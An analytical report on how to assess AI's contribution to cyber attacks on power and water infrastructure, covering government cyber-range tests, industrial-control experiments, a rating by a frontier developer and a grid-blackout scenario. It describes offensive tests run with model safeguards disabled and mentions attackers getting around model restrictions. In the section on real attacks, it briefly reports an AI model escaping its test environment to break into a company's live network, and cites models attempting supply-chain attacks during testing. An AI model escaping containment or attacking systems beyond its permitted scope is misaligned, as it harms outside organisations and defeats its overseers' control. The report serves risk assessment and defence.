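In the framework's scenario, the attacker may use AI to tailor the false information, which can also arrive in an update to the model. The staff member who accepts the advice still has formal authority over the switch, but the attacker has in effect chosen the action. That action may strain neighbouring systems by changing the settings that protect equipment, or the operator's assumptions about which power stations will run. Meanwhile, other tools reuse the same false information, so reversing the original action no longer solves the problem. The operator and the supplier may also disagree about who should investigate, and both may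 lack a procedure for incidents involving AI.

Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the time from the first unsafe behaviour to effective containment, including the time people need to interpret an alert and get a decision. Suppose the other tools act on the assistant's information every 15 minutes. At one operator, staff need 10 minutes to recognise the fault, 20 to reach someone authorised to disconnect the assistant, and 10 to disconnect it and check the result. In those 40 minutes, the tools act on the false information twice. At a second operator, only the supplier can disconnect the assistant, which adds three hours, so the tools act on the false information 14 times. Both operators suffered the same loss of integrity and would have received the same rating, but the second could have a far larger outage.

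The objection is stronger against the federal standards than against MITRE. FIPS 199 tells agencies to consider the national interest, but its levels mostly describe harm to individuals and to the organisation that owns the system. MITRE asks whether a disruption could scale, so the assessor must at least think about spread. It says less about control and response, which affect its scenarios mainly through the assumed length of an outage. In the earlier formula for harm, spread determines how many people are affected, and control and response determine how many days the harm lasts. An assessor can therefore use the three properties to describe how an attack begins and the CSIRO framework to fill in those two numbers.

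The evidence for the framework is uneven. Of the 226 sources that the review kept, 157 dealt with new capabilities and only 23 with how failures spread between systems, and a source could count under both. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on spread is sparse because such failures are hard to observe. They suggest that AI systems protecting neighbouring equipment could react to each other and amplify a disturbance, which is plausible, but an assessor should treat it as a possibility to test. They also defined the framework's five parts before sorting the sources, and concede that this may have favoured evidence that fitted those parts.

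Older incidents, which did not involve AI, provide better evidence that the same technical failure can have very different consequences depending on how people respond. The Saudi plant restarted with the attackers still in its network because the investigators did not recognise the first shutdown as an attack. In Ukraine, staff could operate the grid by hand.

### Safety as a fourth property

Thapa and colleagues list safety alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability among the traditional categories. One practical reason to include safety is that a rating based on the other three would class false data in a billing system and false data in a refinery's safety system alike as losses of integrity, unless the assessor considered injuries separately. Safety can also conflict with availability. When the Saudi plant's safety system stopped production twice, the plant became unavailable.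 Stopping was the safe response to a fault, but an assessor who counted only lost production would have recorded it as a failure.

CISA and its partners define safety separately from security. In their guidance, safety means that the physical process does not harm people or property, while availability, integrity and confidentiality describe information and information systems. A worn valve can make a plant unsafe even when all its data are correct and secret. FIPS 199 similarly treats death and injury as consequences of losing any of the three security properties. If safety became a fourth property, an altered chemical dose would be counted twice, as a loss of integrity and as a loss of safety. A payment system would usually have no safety effects to rate.

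It is therefore clearer to keep safety among the harms, with its own threshold for deaths and injuries, and to ask in every scenario involving physical equipment whether the same attack could also disable whatever is supposed to prevent an injury. For AI, the answer depends on how the operator has installed it. In the earlier calculation, accidents were rare because the safety system failed only one time in a thousand when the plant needed it. If an operator lets one AI model both run the process and decide when to stop it, that failure rate no longer applies, because an attacker who corrupts the model can both cause the dangerous condition and prevent the shutdown.

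## Using tests and incidents to judge what AI adds

In that plant, the operator owns the AI and can limit what it controls. When the attacker supplies the AI, the added risk depends on how much it helps with each step of the attack. Evidence of such help has grown quickly since the spring of 2026, but most of it covers only one or two steps.

A hypothetical attack on a water utility shows why it matters which step AI helps with. The attacker has to take over the office network, cross from there to the control systems, and then stop treatment for long enough to do serious harm. Suppose an attacker without AI has a 30 per cent chance of completing the first step, then a 20 per cent chance at the second and a 5 per cent chance at the third. The chance of completing all three is 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.003, or three in a thousand. A model that raises the first figure to 90 per cent triples the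 chance that the whole attack succeeds. But if the utility's office security is so weak that the attacker already has a 90 per cent chance of getting in, even a model that guaranteed success at this step would raise the overall chance by only a ninth. In both cases, stopping treatment is still the hardest step, and a test on an office network cannot show whether the model would help with it.

An assessor has to establish which step of an attack a piece of evidence concerns, how skilled the attacker is, what that attacker could do without the model, and what the test left out.

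### The Zero Energy results

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network on which testers can stage attacks. It imitates the office network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, not a power company as its name might suggest. AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it was built without a weak route for models to find.

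According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), each model started with a connection to the network but no login. It had to gain administrator control of the research division's computers, and AISI gave it no further guidance.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
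| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |

A technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before. Progress was fast. In April, AISI had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range, a small, weakly defended company network with a planted route. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

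Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of twelve in a row would be *p*¹², which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.78. The true rate is therefore probably above 78 per cent. However, all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they provide a sample of only one for estimating what share of companies' networks the model could take over.

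Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-run company. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to put behind another barrier, so the results mostly concern what an attacker can do after gaining a foothold. The range had automated defences but no security team monitoring it. Zorz adds that AISI had switched off some of Windows' built-in protections because they worked badly in the simulation, and that the computers lacked security updates from September onwards. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards.

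The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might improve the results.

Zero Energy shows that a model can do most of the first step in the water scenario without a skilled person. AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. Some news coverage compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 5 hours and 18 minutes, with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9 rightly objects that this compares passing a test with building one. A baseline would require results from human attackers on the same network.

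### Tests closer to the machinery

AISI also has a range with industrial controls, called Cooling Tower. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, alongside a longer attack on a company network. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but CyberScoop reports that it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad with industrial equipment. A later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few runs, the 95 per cent interval for its success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent.

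The security company Frenos ran many more tests on a narrower task. It gave ten models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and told them to work out the steps to a specific objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, while three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Among models that anyone can download, the best non-American one scored 36.2 per cent and the best American one 5.2 per cent.

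Nobody carried out these plans against a working plant. The models were also given information about the target that a real attacker would have to collect, though Frenos guided them with fairly simple software and thinks a better setup would have raised the scores. Frenos did not name the models, and Sabin does not report how Frenos judged a plan successful or whether safeguards were on. The low scores are therefore hard to interpret, because a model that succeeds 18 per cent of the time may be unable to plan the attack or may be refusing to. If it is refusing, an attacker who found a way round the refusals would be much better off. The 36.2 per cent score is the most useful baseline because attackers can already download the model that achieved it.

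*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report from around the start of September on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that operate pumps and valves in water utilities and other industries. The report found that Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking these controllers. This is evidence that AI can help a person attack the device itself. That help matters only if the attacker can reach the controller and needs to exploit a flaw in it.

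Attackers often don't need to find a new flaw to get into industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that since at least March a group that US agencies link to Iran has been attacking controllers in water, energy and government facilities. The controllers accept connections from the internet, and the group connects with the manufacturer's own software, without exploiting any flaw. It has copied files from the devices and falsified the data on operators' screens. A model that finds new flaws in controllers adds little to an attack on one that is already exposed. AI could add much more where the operator has closed off easy access, or where the attackers can get in but don't know what to do with the equipment.

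Only one of these tests covers both the crossing from other networks and an effect on physical equipment. In October, Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, announced that AI models had met every objective in eight scenarios in its isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models got from a compromise at the network's edge to the control network in just over 16 minutes. A utility that needs 40 minutes to recognise a fault and act on it, like the faster of the two grid operators imagined earlier, would be too late to prevent the crossing. But the attack began with the edge of the network already compromised, and moving a piece of equipment in a laboratory falls far short of keeping a city without water. Booz Allen and Frenos also sell security services, so they benefit if utilities are worried.

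The absence of defenders in tests is a less serious limitation for industrial networks than for office networks. Fewer than 10 per cent of OT networks worldwide have any network monitoring, according to figures in SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, so a laboratory test without defenders may be quite a good model of many real plants.

### What attackers have done with AI

The Chinese state-backed spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is good evidence that AI can carry out much of an intrusion in real networks. Jackson and colleagues recount that the AI found weaknesses, moved between computers and copied data from government agencies and technology companies with little human supervision. They contrast this with the extortion case from earlier that year, in which people were much more involved in directing the AI.

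The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but the uplift to a state is mostly saved staff time, because its skilled hackers could already have broken into many of the same targets. If the AI's share of the work equals the share of staff time it saves, and staff time is the only limit, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. For an infrastructure scenario, this supports assuming more simultaneous intrusions by a capable state. It is not evidence that the state could cause more damage at each site, because the campaign's aim was to steal information.

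The best-documented AI-assisted attack on a utility is still the one in Monterrey. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* reports that the same campaign also involved nine Mexican government targets. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* calls the Monterrey attack the first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment. That description is generous, since the attacker failed to get past the login, and there is still no comparable public case in which AI helped someone cut off a water supply. But the failure is now weak reassurance, because the attacker was using the models available in January.

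Accidents during developers' tests also provide some evidence about real networks. In July an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using flaws it had discovered itself. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats this as proof that AI can complete an attack outside a laboratory. Other models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during tests over the summer. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Those cases are at least as much evidence of weak security on some real networks as of the models' capabilities.

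### Revising a verdict on a water utility

Suppose a group without industrial experience wanted to stop a city's water treatment, and an assessor judged at the start of 2026 that AI might help the group get into the office network but no further. The evidence since then affects the judgment about each step of the attack differently.

| Step | Evidence of help from AI | Likely gain over the baseline | Still untested |
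|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the office network | Zero Energy; the Chinese spying campaign | Large for unskilled attackers; mainly speed and volume for states | Networks with an active security team |
| Cross to the control systems | Booz Allen's laboratory; target-finding in Monterrey | Large where the operator has separated the networks; small where controllers are on the internet | A range of real utilities' networks |
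| Plan and cause a physical effect | Frenos's plans; the controller tests; Booz Allen's laboratory | Probably large for attackers who lack industrial knowledge | Whether the plans work at a real plant |
| Keep the service down | None of these tests | Unknown | Separate safety systems, manual operation and repairs |

The assessor should now accept that AI could plausibly help such a group cause a short outage at a poorly protected utility, if the group can obtain a capable model without effective safeguards. But the evidence can at most move the scenario of a week-long regional outage from "out" to "undecided", because nothing in the table shows that AI can prevent manual operation at dozens of utilities or delay their repairs.

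The low cost of each attempt also strengthens the case for adding up small attacks. At $168 a run, attacking 1,000 office networks would cost $168,000 in model use. The true cost would be higher, because this excludes the work of getting around safeguards and many real networks would need more than one attempt. Even so, money would no longer be much of an obstacle for an organised criminal group.

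### The NCSC's assessment

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's results, called them "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warned against treating them as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, especially those that do not meet its recommended security standards. The NCSC expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if someone responds in time. It also thinks any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, which would include most of the assumptions behind the verdict above.

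The NCSC expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027, since they have been trailing the best models by four to six months. That would be between January and March, counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026. The date is uncertain. AISI, which compared models released up to February 2026, cautioned that the lag did not predict whether open models would match the larger jumps that came afterwards. If they do, safeguards on commercial models will protect utilities much less, and the proviso in the assessor's verdict will be easy to meet.

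A month earlier, the NCSC had warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Even a failed attack, like the one in Monterrey, would arguably fulfil that forecast, so the forecast gives a regulator a reason to prepare but doesn't indicate whether the harm would come near a threshold.

### How OpenAI's models came to be rated Critical

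In August, OpenAI said that, based on preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out the Critical level. By September it had enough evidence to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws. It had also found previously unknown, exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems without help. On 17 November OpenAI gave the same rating to the two GPT-6.2 models.

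The discoveries in browsers and operating systems are relevant to the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold about zero-day exploits. AISI considers its Zero Energy results evidence for the other part, which is about novel attacks carried out from a general goal. Because the two organisations support the rating with different kinds of evidence, it is more convincing than if it rested on a benchmark score alone. A perfect benchmark score also leaves no room to measure how much better the next model is.

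Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, used real software and hardware in some of its tests. On the challenges classed as hard, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite", so the rating does not mean that GPT-6 Astra can break into every system. The comparison also measures progress over the previous model, which the rating does not.

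The evidence behind the rating concerns how well the model attacks computers, and none of it involved a water plant or a power station. The link from that ability to severe harm is a judgement in OpenAI's framework that the path is plausible. The rating therefore includes no estimate of how many people would try to attack infrastructure, how often they would succeed or how long a service would be down. It also describes the model's abilities before safeguards are applied, although safeguards greatly affect the risk. OpenAI restricts help with higher-risk cyber work in the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and gives a more permissive version only to approved security users, whom it monitors. An attacker with the public version would have to get around those restrictions to come close to AISI's results.

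### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Jackson and colleagues argue that assessors should combine capability tests with evidence about attackers and the impact of attacks, because a threshold based on capability alone is only weakly connected to real-world outcomes. Events in 2026 support this argument. The attacks on exposed controllers did harm with hardly any technical capability, and models improved enormously without a matching rise in attacks. In early November the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being discovered.

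A test cannot measure what attackers want. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but does not expect it to fundamentally change their goals. A criminal who wants a ransom may have no use for a model's ability to damage turbines.

The lack of a rise in attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. By early November GPT-6 Astra had been available for only two months, while the attackers who cut the power in Ukraine in 2015 had begun studying their target about six months beforehand. Software makers had also been fixing flaws at record rates, partly thanks to AI, and these fixes may have temporarily held attacks down.

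Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that capability is the part of the risk that someone can test before release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*), and OpenAI launched it the following week with tighter safeguards. During testing, there were no attacks enabled by the model to count, and waiting for those figures would have meant letting attacks happen first.

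This is a good argument for testing capability early and using the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, but not for treating the results as a measure of risk. It also relies on tests to show that a model is not dangerous, and they are much better at showing that one is. GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of a network is proof that it has the ability, but GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated failures could mean either that it lacks the ability or that it needed more time, money or better instructions. AISI acknowledges that it might have succeeded with them. Booz Allen makes the related criticism that testing a model by itself understates the danger, because attackers also give it tools and software to direct its work.

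On AISI's earlier ranges, models' performance rose steadily each time the computing power they could use was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. This suggests that a developer who wants to rule out a capability should repeat a failed test with several times the budget and the best available tools. If the model gets further each time, its failures reflect the limited budget and don't rule out the capability.

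## A detailed scenario of an AI-enabled blackout in the United States

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report from the research non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts with $100 billion in economic damage and works back to the blackout that would cause it, how attackers could bring that blackout about, and who would be able and willing to try. Tests of a model, by contrast, start with its abilities and leave open how much harm they could lead to. The report's lead author is probably Matthew van der Merwe, because another GovAI study, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), lists a forthcoming report on the power grid by van der Merwe and colleagues. That would date the grid report to the middle of 2026 or later.

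GovAI asked whether AI developers should adopt costly safeguards once a model could help with such an attack. It concluded that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for these safeguards and that $10 billion may be a more useful one.

### From $100 billion to a week without power

GovAI estimates that causing $100 billion in damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. Those figures imply a cost for each person and day:

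$100 billion ÷ (100 million people × 7 days) ≈ $143

This is the source of the $140 daily rate used earlier to place three electricity systems. The rate is inferred from GovAI's round numbers and is no more exact than they are. If "roughly a week" could mean five to ten days, the rate could be anywhere from $200 to $100. The rate is also the same for every day, although later days probably cost more, as food spoils and backup generators run out of fuel.

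Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack* cites an estimate by Dragos and the consultancy Brattle that provides a rough check on the figure. An attack affecting 100,000 customers (metered homes or businesses) could cost nearly $39 million a day, or about $390 per customer. Assuming 2.5 people per customer, that is about $156 per person per day, close to GovAI's implied rate.

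According to GovAI, the blackout would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded cyber attack on a grid. A comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine gives the same result. If 225,000 customers, or about 560,000 people, lost power for three hours, the total was about 70,000 person-days. GovAI's blackout comes to 700 million person-days, 10,000 times as many. There is even less American data to extrapolate from. Michael Ball, who runs the electricity industry's threat-sharing centre, said in December 2025 that no loss of electricity, presumably in North America, had been linked to a cyber attack (Washington Times, 2025).

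### Two routes to the blackout

GovAI examined two ways attackers could cause the damage. They could physically damage critical grid equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it.

A grid has to keep supply and demand in balance at every moment. When the two diverge too far, protective devices disconnect equipment to save it, which can upset the balance elsewhere and cause a cascade of further disconnections. The equipment survives, however, and *Electric grid cyberattack* (Tomes, 2024), a preliminary threat model written during a two-week research sprint, estimates that operators can usually reverse a cascade within 24 hours. So although a cascade could cut off power to 100 million people, attackers would have to do more to keep it off for a week.

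Recovery takes much longer when equipment is damaged, because manufacturers build large generators and transformers to order, which takes months. But attackers would have to defeat the protective devices at many sites to damage enough of this equipment.

GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck on either route. The main constraint seems to be coordination, because attackers would have to apply many different skills at dozens or even hundreds of sites. In contrast, Halstead and Righetti studied an attack in which a worm, a program that spreads by itself, destroys data on large numbers of computers. They identify one especially hard task in that attack, writing a very powerful kind of exploit, and a developer can test whether a model can do it. No test of a single skill would show whether a model had made the grid attack feasible.

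An invented example shows why the number of targets matters so much. Suppose attackers need hidden access to 100 utilities for six months while they prepare. Each utility has a 1 per cent chance a month of finding them, and one discovery alerts all the others. The chance that nobody finds them is

0.99^(100 × 6) ≈ 0.0024, or about one in 400

The chance of success is 55 per cent with ten utilities instead of 100, although each intrusion is just as difficult. Real attackers can improve their odds by breaking into more sites than they need, and utilities do not always share what they find. Volt Typhoon remained in some networks for years.

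Regulation may also have left the grid open to attacks on many small targets. GAO reported in 2019 that the threshold for which electricity companies must follow the full set of grid security standards was based on an analysis that had not evaluated a coordinated attack on dispersed targets. Attackers could therefore have attacked many systems at once that were each too small for the full rules to apply.

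### The scenarios of 2015 and 2024

The best-known earlier scenario is *Business Blackout*, which the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies published in 2015. Insurance Journal reported that the scenario's blackout left 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC without power and caused economic losses of up to $1 trillion. In the middle version of the three, malware damages 50 generators. Operators restore half the power within three days and 90 per cent within 21. Direct losses are $130 billion, and indirect effects over the following five years bring the total to $544 billion.

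This blackout is almost the same size as GovAI's. If power returns steadily between those dates, an average of 75 per cent of people are without it for the first three days and 30 per cent for the next 18. That is equivalent to everyone losing power for 7.65 days, or about 710 million person-days, compared with GovAI's 700 million. Direct losses come to about $180 per person per day.

With indirect losses included, however, the rate is about $765 per person per day. At that rate, a blackout affecting 100 million people would cause $100 billion in damage in about a day and a third, which is not much longer than an ordinary cascade might last. This probably overstates the cost of a brief blackout, which may not cause a proportional share of the indirect losses from a three-week crisis. Even so, unless assessors specify which losses count, they could reach very different conclusions about how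 difficult the attack is.

Lloyd's and Cambridge had experts design and review the attack but published few technical details for security reasons, so readers had to take much of its feasibility on trust. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that used the scenario in its own analysis, noted that only 10 per cent of the targeted generators had to be taken down. If so, attackers would have to target about 500 generators to damage 50, which is at or beyond the top of GovAI's range of dozens to hundreds.

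Tomes doubted that damaging 50 generators, as in the Lloyd's scenario, would be enough, and estimated that attackers would have to damage around 400 to keep half the power off for longer than a day. With only 50 damaged, the other 90 per cent of generating capacity would be undamaged, and most gas and renewable plants, which make up roughly 60 per cent of US capacity, can restart quickly.

Lloyd's had assumed that companies would hesitate to reconnect their plants until they understood what had damaged the generators. Tomes thought this hesitation would last only if the attackers struck again. In the version Tomes considered most plausible, the attackers use generators under their control to make the grid's frequency swing, wait until power is nearly restored, and repeat the attack. Officials then keep much of the grid off while investigators search for the cause. Colonial Pipeline showed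 similar caution in 2021, when it shut down a major American fuel pipeline for six days although the ransomware had reached only its office computers. Tomes knew of no real attack that had used frequency swings in this way and called the scenario highly speculative.

Lloyd's wrote its scenario before modern language models existed, and Tomes judged the models of 2024 to be far from sufficient for such an attack. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the most advanced at the time, solved 26.7 per cent of high-school-level hacking challenges and 2.5 per cent of professional ones. Tomes's subjective guess was that the chance of a $100 billion grid attack was possibly 0.1 to 1 per cent a year. In 2025 Halstead still described "a very high capability bar" in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, because an attack involves very diverse tasks and a lot of autonomous action in unfamiliar surroundings.

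That part of the case is now much weaker, because in 2026 models took over a hardened office network without help and moved equipment in an industrial laboratory. Tomes also expected models to know too little about industrial systems, since manufacturers keep the details private. The laboratory results count against this too, at least for common equipment. Tomes's objection to the 50 generators still stands, because better AI does not stop undamaged power stations from restarting.

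### Why $10 billion may be a better trigger

Withholding or restricting a model is worthwhile only if the model would otherwise add substantially to the risk. That depends on who would gain the ability to attack. Halstead and Righetti use a scale of attackers adapted from RAND, with rough numbers for each level from their own small survey. The lowest level, hobbyists, is omitted here.

| Level | Resources for one operation | Examples | Estimated number |
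|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One capable person for several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals for several months, up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups | 100 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 100 specialists for a year, up to $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10 to 50 |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists for years, up to $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

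GovAI thinks an AI that could put a $100 billion grid attack within reach of lower-skilled attackers would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. Those risks would give its developer stronger reasons to restrict the model than the risk to the grid. Lower-skilled attackers are also less likely to lack the will to attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that terrorist groups may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure because they are harder to hold accountable or fear retaliation less.

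For the leading states, by contrast, GovAI considers it unclear how making the attack easier would affect the risk. They may already be capable of the attack, so AI might add little to their ability. The prospect of retaliation or escalation also appears to restrain them considerably outside an active conflict.

GovAI judges $10 billion attacks to be "qualitatively easier". One reason, inferred from the implied cost of $140 per person per day, may be that attackers would not have to keep the power off for more than a day. A single very large cascade that cut off 70 million people for one day would cause about $10 billion in damage. This would still be 1,000 times as disruptive as the Ukrainian blackout. Damage on that scale has a precedent outside the grid. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya, a Russian data-wiping attack that spread around the world in 2017, cost about $10 billion.

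GovAI's argument about low-skilled attackers depends on developers having safeguards for those other, more serious risks. If a model's cyber abilities were far more advanced than its other dangerous abilities, the grid might be the first place where it did serious harm. The argument about leading states is also harder to apply to the states at level 4. They probably cannot mount the $100 billion attack today, so AI could make a real difference to them. Some of them may also be in a conflict already, which is the exception GovAI allows for. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* covers this situation.

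GovAI's suggested threshold of $10 billion may be too high, because a state that limits damage to avoid retaliation might well stay below it. In one scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the attacker wants to be able to cause billions of dollars in losses during a future crisis, but "not so much damage that it would trigger unequivocal retaliation". About a million customers lose power. At 2.5 people per customer and $140 per person per day, the outage would cost $350 million a day, so losses would pass $1 billion on the third day but take about four weeks to reach $10 billion.

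### Whether AI agents would loosen the constraint

GovAI treats coordination as the current constraint. If it is the main obstacle, AI agents that can run long operations by themselves might remove it. The discussion below of how long the constraint will last is inference.

Suppose that breaking into one utility and preparing the attack there takes five specialists six months, or 2.5 person-years. Attacking 100 utilities would then take 250 person-years. A level 5 state with 1,000 specialists could do this in three months, but a level 4 state, with only 100 person-years available, could not. If AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, as it did with the tactical work in the Chinese spying campaign of 2025, people would have to supply only 25 to 50 person-years, which a level 4 state could manage. A criminal group of ten working for six months could supply only five person-years, so AI would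 have to do 98 per cent of the work.

On these numbers, the 10 to 50 states at level 4 would be the first attackers to benefit. Criminals might benefit soon after, since models already worked without human guidance on AISI's office network.

AI could also give defenders less time to discover the attackers. In the earlier example with 100 utilities, cutting the preparation from six months to one week would raise the chance of remaining undetected from 0.25 per cent to about 79 per cent. The second figure may be too high because it assumes that attackers are no easier to notice when they work faster.

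Attackers can already reach many targets at once. The Chinese campaign targeted about 30 organisations, and the Center for AI Safety reports that cyber attacks hit more than 100 American water facilities in July 2026. But each of those attacks could succeed even if the others failed. An attack on the grid would have to disable the right combination of sites at the right time, on a system that changes with the weather and with demand, and the attackers could not rehearse it. Nobody has published a test of whether AI agents can do this. A developer could test it by giving a team of agents 20 separately defended simulated utilities and a goal that requires most of the utilities to fail within the same hour.

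AI agents would be less help to attackers in keeping the power off. Repair crews can drive to a substation and operate it by hand, and software cannot stop them. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) describes human operators as a non-digital barrier between attackers and physical effects, and as a means of recovery. He warns that putting AI into more critical systems could weaken both. Attackers who use AI would find it easier to cause a long blackout if the grid relied on AI that they could corrupt. Lohn also expects AI to improve defenders' skills, especially at the small and medium-sized organisations that run much of the infrastructure.

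Changes in the grid could make a coordinated attack harder or easier. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory, argues that solar panels and batteries spread across the country can make the grid more resilient by greatly increasing the number of targets an attacker must disrupt. CSIS, by contrast, lists fragmentation as a weakness of American energy infrastructure. Both can be right, since fragmentation makes it easier to find one poorly defended company but harder to disable hundreds. But Johns Hopkins APL also notes that energy start-ups are using AI to control many solar panels and batteries together. An attacker who took over one such company could reach thousands of devices without breaking into each one separately.

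AI agents therefore seem likely to help attackers much more with getting into many sites than with prolonging the outage. This makes it less safe to assume that the difficulty of coordination will keep level 4 states from carrying out the $100 billion attack. It also strengthens GovAI's case for the $10 billion threshold, because a one-day cascade would require broad access, which agents could provide, but not a long outage.

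### What the extra detail provides

This argument depends on a detailed scenario, because a broad one would include every model that could conceivably help an attacker. By working through the attack, GovAI could identify coordination as the ability to test for, and could distinguish attackers for whom AI would matter from those for whom it might not. It could also question the threshold itself, which a broad scenario takes as given.

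Because the analysis is so detailed, GovAI's findings cover only one sector and two attack routes. A route that nobody has analysed could have a different bottleneck. Tomes mentions one in which attackers hijack huge numbers of air conditioners and heaters to make electricity demand swing, but sets it aside because it would probably take too many devices. A single flaw in a widely sold appliance could change that judgement, even if attackers got no better at coordinating.

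Detailed scenarios can also contradict each other. Bauer, Pileggi and Sekar's *Securing the Grid* attributes experts' disagreements about which threats to the grid are most pressing to inconsistencies in how they model those threats. For example, Lloyd's and Tomes considered the same grid and a similar blackout, but Lloyd's thought attackers would have to damage 50 generators and Tomes thought 400, mainly because they disagreed about how soon operators would be willing to restore power.

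## Where qualitative judgements fail and how to test them

The disagreement between Lloyd's and Tomes is easy to see because it is between two numbers, 50 generators and 400. Disagreements about likelihood are harder to spot because assessors usually express likelihood in words or broad bands. Two experts can both call a blackout "unlikely", one meaning a 5 per cent chance and the other 30 per cent, without noticing that they disagree.

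### What readers think the words mean

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, described in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) how a 1951 estimate from his office called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but an official who had read the estimate took it to mean something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

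Later experiments found the same problem among ordinary readers. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested people in 24 countries on sentences from the UN climate panel's reports. Readers took the probabilities to be closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. Anyone who makes the same mistake with cyber risk will think a "highly unlikely" attack is more probable than the analyst does.

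Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people statements that used the US intelligence agencies' official probability words. Readers without a guide interpreted the words as officially defined 32 per cent of the time on average. Putting the numerical range in brackets after each word raised this to 66 per cent. A table of definitions one click away made little difference, so an agency that defines its terms only in an appendix should expect most readers to misunderstand them.

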